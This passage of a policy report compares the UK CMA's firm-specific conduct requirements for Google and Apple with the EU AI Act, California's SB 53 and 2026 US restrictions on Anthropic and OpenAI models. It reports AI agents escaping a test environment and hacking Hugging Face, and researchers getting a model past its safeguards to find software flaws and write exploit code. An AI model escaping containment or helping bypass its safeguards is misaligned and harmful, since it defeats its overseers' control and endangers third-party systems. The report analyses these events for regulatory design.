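The other requirement of 17 June is the regime's closest parallel to putting voluntary AI testing into law. It obliges Google to help people transfer their search data to other companies. For example, someone who wants a travel app to suggest holidays based on their past searches can authorise the app to collect the data from Google. Google must provide the tools for this free of charge, as the CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) explains.

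Google already offered a data portability tool in the UK voluntarily. It had one that complied with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which the CMA's *Data portability CR notice* refers to in its definitions. The academic project Shaping Competition in the Digital Age supported making the offer a legal duty, which it called necessary and proportionate. It asked the CMA to clarify which data the duty covered and how the duty fitted with data protection law.

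The duty may make little difference to what people can do on the day it starts, but Google would now risk a penalty if it withdrew the tool from British users or started charging for it. Other companies can therefore invest in products that depend on the data with less fear of losing it.

A similar rule could protect AISI's access to models. If a developer already lets AISI test its models before release, a requirement to continue would add little burden at first, and would prevent the developer from withdrawing access when a result was embarrassing or a launch was urgent. The request for a clearer definition of the data also applies here, because a duty to provide access would have to specify which version of the model AISI could test and for how many days.

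The parallel with AI testing is limited because Google, once it has built its tool, can serve a new company at little extra cost, whereas every new AI model needs fresh tests and more help from the developer's staff. Google's offer was also voluntary only in Britain, since the EU required an equivalent by law. The CMA has therefore shown that it can make a company keep doing something it already does under another jurisdiction's law, but not yet that it can turn purely voluntary co-operation into a legal duty without losing some of the goodwill.

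### The choice screen

The fourth draft from January was still a proposal in the autumn. It would require a choice screen in Chrome and make the existing screens on Android phones legally mandatory, according to *The UK digital markets regime in action* (2026), by the law firm Kennedys. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age liked a feature that would let people try a search service before settling on it, but criticised the CMA for leaving important decisions to Google, particularly how many services the screen would show.

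On 23 September, the CMA published a stricter version, which also admitted some AI assistants. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reported that the screen would have twelve places and that Chrome users on computers and Apple's mobile devices could not skip it. The trial of a new service would last at least a week. Google would also have to ask people once a year to choose a default, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Faces UK Push To Put AI Assistants on Android* (2026). Comments closed on 9 October. The CMA published the responses on 26 October, including 36 pages from Google, and was analysing them, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026).

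In its response to the January drafts, the Knight Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) doubted that choice screens would achieve much, citing a consensus in the research that such measures had failed on their own to change market conditions in Europe. More broadly, it argued that the CMA's package did not address the causes of Google's market power. It pointed to criticism that an American court's remedies still allowed Google to pay to be the default search engine.

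This criticism is serious because the CMA itself found in 2025 that default positions and payments to Apple helped keep rivals small. The annual prompt and the trial period may make the British screen more effective than earlier ones. But people who have used Google for twenty years may well choose it again, and none of the three requirements already in place stops the payments. KGI objects to the rules the CMA chose, and the Act would let the CMA choose stronger ones. Similarly, an AI regulator with the power to write a rule for one developer might still fail to address the most serious danger, because a rule that did so would be the hardest to defend.

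### The app store commitments

On 10 February 2026, less than four months after designating Apple and Google in mobile platforms, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from them. The law firm Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* (2026) summarises the commitments. Both companies promised to tell businesses more about how they review and rank apps and how they use the businesses' data. Apple also promised to give developers a way to request access to functions within its iPhone and iPad operating systems.

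Most of these promises concern information and procedure. For example, a small company that wants its payment app to use an iPhone function that Apple's own app uses can now request it through an agreed process. Apple can still refuse, so the value of this promise depends on how often Apple agrees and how long it takes. The CMA would need those figures to judge whether the commitments are working.

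The commitments also have little legal force of their own, because they did not settle a formal investigation. If Apple or Google broke a promise, the CMA would have to impose a conduct requirement and then show that the company had broken that requirement before it could issue a fine. For the publisher requirement, the CMA took just over ten months to go from the draft to a duty in force. A company that broke a promise might therefore have most of a year before it faced a penalty.

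The CMA cannot directly enforce the app store commitments, but monitoring them is less of a problem because Apple and Google are designated firms. The CMA can send them information notices about how they review apps or handle requests, and so compel them to reveal whether they are keeping their commitments. Google must name a responsible manager and send regular compliance reports for its search requirements, but neither firm automatically has to do so for its app store commitments.

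This combination might suit AI developers that already co-operate with AISI. Testing could stay voluntary while the law required developers to say truthfully which models they had tested and what they had found. This arrangement would preserve more goodwill than compulsory testing and give the government early warning if co-operation broke down.

Voluntary commitments on frontier AI testing would only work with a credible threat behind them. Apple and Google know that the CMA can replace their promises with binding rules. A developer that breaks a promise to AISI, by contrast, faces bad publicity and perhaps a new law some years later. The app store commitments are therefore weak evidence that voluntary arrangements work when the regulator cannot impose binding rules.

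### How long it took

Months in the table start from the day the CMA opened its investigation into Google Search. The dates before June 2026 come from the CMA's case page.

| Date | Event | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | The CMA opens its investigation | 0 |
| 24 June 2025 | It proposes to designate Google and publishes a plan of possible measures | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2025 | It designates Google | 8.8 |
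| 28 January 2026 | It publishes the four draft requirements | 12.5 |
| 3 June 2026 | It imposes the publisher requirement | 16.6 |
| 17 June 2026 | It imposes the fair ranking and data portability requirements | 17.1 |
| 23 September 2026 | It publishes a revised choice screen proposal | 20.3 |
| 3 December 2026 | Most of the publisher requirement comes into force | 22.6 |
| 3 January 2027 | Google's first compliance report is due | 23.6 |
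| 3 March 2027 | Page-level controls become compulsory | 25.6 |

Designation took almost nine of the 22.6 months before the first publisher duties took effect. The CMA then took 3.6 months to publish its drafts and just over four to consult and decide, and it gave Google six months to prepare. The 17.1 months for fair ranking and data portability run only to the day the CMA imposed those requirements, so they exclude any time it gave Google to prepare.

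The CMA could have been quicker. It didn't consult on the requirements until after the designation, and it chose to allow six months for implementation. But it was using new powers for the first time, against a company with good reason to examine each step, and a new AI regulator would be in the same position.

With a delay this long, a frontier AI rule based on the models that existed when the investigation began would be badly out of date by the time it took effect. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, as the government found in its tests, it grows more than twentyfold in 22.6 months. It would grow nearly sevenfold in the 13.8 months counted from designation.

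Much of this delay would occur only once, because a regulator that had already designated the leading developers could begin with a draft rule. The CMA's four months from draft to decision are a better guide to how fast such a regulator could act, provided that the developer needed little time to prepare.

Careful drafting can also avoid the need for a new rule. On 19 May 2026, fifteen days before the CMA imposed the publisher requirement, Google announced a major redesign of its search service, including AI agents. The requirement applied to the new AI features too, because the CMA had defined such features by what they do and named AI Overviews and AI Mode only as examples.

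## Uniform duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The European Union and California both regulate frontier AI through uniform duties, which are worded the same for every developer above a threshold. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025.

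The EU AI Act and SB 53 both leave the choice of tests largely to developers, who can change them quickly. The laws' definitions of which models and incidents count have proved much harder to keep up to date. Critics who say that uniform duties are too rigid for a technology that changes every few months are therefore only partly right about these two laws.

### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act's strictest duties on model developers, which it calls providers, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying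 two numbers).

A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. The two models would probably have very similar abilities, but the presumption would apply only to the second.

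Compute is still a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. But it is becoming a worse guide to capability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) attributes this to more efficient training, distillation (a small model learns from a larger one's outputs) and reinforcement learning (a model improves by trial and error). Each can produce a capable model with compute below the threshold.

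The threshold can also catch too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Raising the threshold would exempt some of these but miss more of the small, capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

The AI Act gives the Commission two ways to deal with this. First, it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, which matters for AI agents. This resembles the CMA's designation of firms under the DMCC Act, but the Commission designates individual models, so it might have to start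 again when a developer replaces one.

Second, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief EU countries on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Procedural rules for enforcement headed the Commission's list of priorities for 2026, LexisNexis reported in February, and in April Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. The official text of 27 July 2026 still had the original number.

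So the law is less rigid here than the Commission's record suggests. Any new threshold would help some European companies and burden others, which probably explains part of the delay. A regulator that designated firms one at a time would not need to agree on a threshold, but companies and governments could put the same pressure on it over each designation.

### From a general duty to a set of tests

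Article 55 of the Act contains the main duties for models with systemic risk. As the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
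- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The article refers to the state of the art instead of naming a test or setting a pass mark, so an evaluation that was good enough in 2025 may fall short a year later without any change to the law. This addresses the worry that a statutory list of tests would soon be too easy, but it also leaves companies unsure what would satisfy the regulator.

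The Code of Practice is meant to reduce that uncertainty. It is voluntary, and a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. In Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the main steps for a new model are roughly these:

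1. The company writes a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks.
2. It identifies the risks, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model and working out how the harm might occur.
4. It compares the results with risk levels that it has defined in advance, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if the risk is unacceptable.
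5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time it releases it.

The company makes the decision in step four. It reports to the AI Office but does not need the office's approval to release the model. Under the Code, companies should use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, with some exceptions, such as when a company searches for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

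Even with the Code, companies need further explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a whole report on one of the chapter's ten commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. A company must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power. The report adds a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities. The CMA's interpretative notes similarly explain a conduct requirement, but the CMA can write them for one company's products, whereas the Commission's checklist has to suit every provider.

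Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

Article 55 still applies to Meta despite its refusal to sign the Code. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. In practice, the Commission would have to assess Meta's methods individually, much as the CMA might assess Google's if Google departed from the CMA's interpretative notes. A uniform duty can therefore lead to individual treatment, particularly for the firms least willing to co-operate.

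### The Commission's power to test models

Under section 69 of the DMCC Act, the company runs the test that the regulator orders, whereas the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can do this either to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work.

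The Commission can demand access to a model through an API, which lets outside software use the model, or through other technical means, including source code. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards, which may make an evaluation unnecessary.

What testers can learn will depend partly on how deep this access goes. Through an ordinary API, they may see only the safeguarded version that customers use. With the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, they could remove the safeguards and look for abilities that the safeguards hide. A draft of the detailed rules included access to weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS. The final rules, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing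 Act*, took effect on 10 August 2026 and cover the technical means of access and the selection of experts.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures apply to one provider and one model, so the EU's uniform law can lead to something close to a firm-specific requirement. The CMA can act earlier, because it can write a rule for a designated firm without first finding a problem with the firm's compliance. The Commission needs evidence of a serious concern before it can use this power to require a particular safeguard, although every provider already has a general duty to reduce systemic risks.

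Article 93 also lets the Commission make a provider's commitments binding by decision if the provider offers them during a structured dialogue. The commitments that Apple and Google gave the CMA about their app stores in February 2026 are not binding. The EU's arrangement is better for AI testing, because a developer can still propose its own solution but cannot abandon it when a launch becomes urgent.

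The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine under the EU AI Act at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The fixed sum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of €15 million instead of €1.5 million. The DMCC Act has no equivalent fixed sum.

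Unlike the DMCC Act, the EU AI Act sets the same maximum fine whether a provider breaks its main duties or refuses access for a test. Still, a company expecting a very profitable release may be able to bear a 3% fine, and the power to restrict the model would then matter more.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

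The start went ahead as planned even though the EU delayed other parts of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in employment, moved to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted that the proposed delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The EU can therefore change a uniform law, but these amendments took from November 2025, when the Commission proposed them, to July 2026, and their main effect on the rules for high-risk systems was to postpone them.

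The European Commission expected to use talks with providers before penalties. It calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers when they are not enough. It had already held such talks during the year before enforcement, and providers had to notify it when they knew that they were developing one of the most advanced models. The talks resemble the CMA's participative approach, except that they concern how a company meets an existing duty, not what the duty should be.

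The first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them.

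That is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it means that developers under the same duty are not supervised equally. It is also less transparent than the British regime in one respect, because outsiders do not know which AI developers the Commission questioned. The CMA publishes what it requires of Google and why.

Staffing will limit how many models the AI Office can test itself. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The CMA planned to have about 200 people for a handful of digital firms. These figures cover different kinds of work, but they suggest that uniform duties reduce staffing needs less than one might expect. The regulator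 does not have to draft a rule for each firm, but someone still has to read each firm's framework and judge whether its tests are adequate.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no clear sign that it had done so, or fined a model provider under the Act, by early December. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to act, since the CMA took more than eight months to make its first designation.

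### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 grants fewer powers. It followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and State Senator Scott Wiener used them to expand SB 53. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025) presented the new version as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. According to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), the technology industry lobbied against parts of the bill, and the final law left out some provisions on safety and liability.

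SB 53's main duties are to publish and report. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and a later Illinois law also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

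*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind this design. Lawmakers risk entrenching poor rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they need for later laws. It lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and relies on government bodies to verify what the companies say.

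SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It gives no state body a power like that in Article 92 of the EU AI Act to obtain a model and test it, and the Carnegie report says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. If a developer claims that its model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, the state has little means of checking the claim. AISI has no statutory powers, but it may learn more than California can about a model that its developer chooses to share.

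The definitions are slow to change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update terms such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can adopt the changes. The Commission can revise its compute threshold itself, so the EU's law is more flexible on this point, at least on paper.

### One duty, different tests

The choice of tests is more flexible. Under both regimes, each developer writes its own detailed rules, so two companies with the same legal duty can test for different things. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. The EU does this less directly. Companies that sign the Code commit to implementing their frameworks, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

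Biological weapons are a good example, because almost every developer's framework covers them. When the EU published its Code in July 2025, OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework dating from April and Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy dating from May. Both set capability levels at which the company would need stronger safeguards, but they defined those levels differently.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
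|---|---|---|
| Weapons in the category | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| First level | The model gives meaningful help that enables someone with basic technical training to create a known threat | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| Higher level | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process without a human | The model substantially increases the abilities of a state weapons programme with moderate resources |

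The first levels are similar, though OpenAI's covers creating a threat and Anthropic's also covers using it. The higher levels would need quite different tests. For OpenAI's, testers would check whether the model could operate laboratory equipment by itself, and for Anthropic's, how much it could add to the work of a team of government scientists. A model that could direct an automated laboratory to make a known, tightly regulated pathogen would reach OpenAI's higher level, but it might not reach Anthropic's, because a state programme could perhaps make the same pathogen already.

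This is strong evidence that a uniform duty does not force every company to run the same tests. A developer that finds a better way to measure biological risk can revise its framework without waiting for a legislature or a regulator. Developers also know their own models best, and it would be a mistake to require all of them by law to use one company's methods.

But the companies tailor the frameworks themselves, and they have an interest in the result. A developer that promises a specific test before each release risks a penalty if it skips one, but if it had promised only "appropriate evaluation", it could skip the same test and probably remain within its framework. A framework that is more useful to the public therefore creates more legal risk for the company that wrote it. The Carnegie report lists the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make as it implements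 the law, and this choice may be the most important.

Different frameworks also make companies hard to compare. A model that has reached its developer's higher level is not necessarily more dangerous than a model that is still below the higher level set by another developer. The Code makes comparison easier by requiring signatories to cover the same four risks, but it lets each company define its own levels for them.

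The CMA wrote the publisher requirement for Google, although Google knew its systems best and told the CMA what was feasible. Under the approach that California and the EU have taken to AI, Google would have written its own policy on publishers' content and the regulator would have checked whether Google followed it. Google at first resisted giving publishers controls over fine-tuning, so those controls would probably have been weaker. Writing a rule takes more expertise than checking compliance, but it lets the regulator ask for something the company would not have volunteered.

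### When an incident falls outside the definitions

The strongest evidence that uniform laws are rigid comes from the incidents of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. California, where OpenAI is based, already had incident reporting rules for frontier AI in SB 53, but the law did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

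The law's wording probably explains why. As signed in 2025, SB 53 counted loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it caused death or bodily injury. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers may cause neither. Most people would still expect a safety regulator to hear about it, especially since the next such incident might involve a hospital.

Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, thought the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). The gap in the law was clear, but in November Ziosi's report still listed sufficient information on serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

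The same kind of incident raised a different problem in the EU, where the AI Act's coverage was in doubt. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies about hacks involving their models by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. By October it was investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts over whether the Act covered models that escape from a testing environment.

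The Act may not cover unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that an unreleased model it is testing falls under this exclusion. The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That argument is easier to make about a model the company later releases than about one it only uses internally. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the same gap in Britain when they called for controls on training, containment and internal use.

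Even good developer-written frameworks cannot close gaps in the law's coverage. A company can promise to report more than the law requires, but its promise does not extend the regulator's powers to models or incidents the law does not cover.

A regulator with powers like the CMA's could have responded with a new requirement for OpenAI alone, covering containment during tests and the reporting of any escape. It would not have had to wait for a new statute or decide what every other developer should do. But it could have done this only if its own statute covered internal testing. The CMA cannot go beyond its three objectives and thirteen types of requirement, and a British AI law that applied to models "placed on the market" would leave its regulator with the same doubt the Commission now faces.

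## Case-by-case control of AI developers in the United States in 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted the newest models of two developers, first Anthropic and then OpenAI. No American statute requires a licence to release an AI model, and an executive order President Donald Trump signed that month expressly avoided creating such a requirement. The government instead used export controls against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI. It got results within days but published neither its reasons nor the standard the companies had to meet.

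### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for the following:

- The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark.
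- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together select those partners, which get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days before public release. Officials shortened the period after industry representatives argued that the longer one would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

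Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but the provision does not ban licensing, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

The voluntary process also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model, that major developers might decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, the process would apparently not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

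### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In a Reuters story carried by teiss, a person close to the company said the government had also approved the release.

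At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter, according to a Bloomberg story reposted by News Times (2026).

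Americans could in theory have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. The American order therefore left British customers without access too, although Britain had no law of the kind that Reynolds has warned could cut the country off from leading models.

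Lutnick's letter justified the order on the grounds that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

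Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government does not appear to have published an assessment that outsiders could compare with it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

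The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited two powers in this one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

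Neither power clearly covers what the department did. It had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests legislators did not think it already had that power. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national.

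A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, members of Congress asked in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. Kessler later said that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences. This answer was incomplete because the department had also relied on its power over emerging technologies, and the members were asking about the procedure attached to that power.

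On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his second letter that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

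In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5, but it makes the original order harder to justify, because the old safeguards were the ones in place on 12 June.

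Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, help from its staff with testing, and computing power for research. A testing statute might have required much the same. The government got these commitments in under three weeks, although Anthropic says some of them continued work it was already doing.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability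 and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

The government does not seem to have cited any legal power, and it did not strictly need one to make a request. But refusing would have been risky for OpenAI. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and officials had cautioned it against releasing the model without approval, according to a source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*.

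OpenAI began previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June with about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. The company did see some reason for caution, acknowledging that although the model had not reached the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own framework, such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

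CAISI then carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would go on general release two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". The official added that the executive order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates what section 3(c) does.

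### The framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August and showed it to a small group of companies, but decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, requires secure storage and detailed access logs, and assigns the review to officials from several parts of the government instead of a single office. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

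The benchmark has to stay secret for the same reasons as any dangerous-capability test, but those reasons do not justify hiding who reviews a model, how long they have, or how a company can contest the result. Secrecy may also weaken the scheme. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies might not join because they had not seen the framework.

The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) examined it for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions*. He noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain, since AISI tested Fable 5 before its release by agreement with Anthropic, and a secret American rule could end such access without Britain having a say.

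### Days in Washington, months in London

The table compares the two American restrictions with the CMA's publisher requirement for Google.

| | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 | Google's publisher requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Export licence order | Request | Binding notice under the DMCC Act |
| Time to take effect | About 90 minutes | Not public | 309 days from the published draft |
| Official reasons | In a private letter | Not published | Published |
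| Public consultation | None | None | Four weeks |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days | Until the designation ends, unless the CMA revokes it |

The speed was an advantage. If a British regulator had published a draft rule on the day Fable 5 went on sale and then moved at the CMA's pace, the rule would have taken effect in April 2027. By then the model would have been well behind the frontier, and people would have had ten months to misuse it.

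If the Commerce Department had consulted Anthropic for even a day, it would have learned that a rule against foreign users would shut out Americans as well. A proportionality test like the CMA's would also have mattered, because the department was eventually satisfied with a new classifier. Officials who thought the danger was immediate might still have wanted Fable 5 offline while Anthropic built the classifier, but they would have had to explain why the danger justified withdrawing a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

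Court review was also difficult. The lawsuit against the Anthropic order could achieve less once Lutnick lifted the controls, and OpenAI had received no formal decision to challenge. The executive order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. Google, by contrast, can challenge a conduct requirement in the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal.

### The argument over de facto licensing

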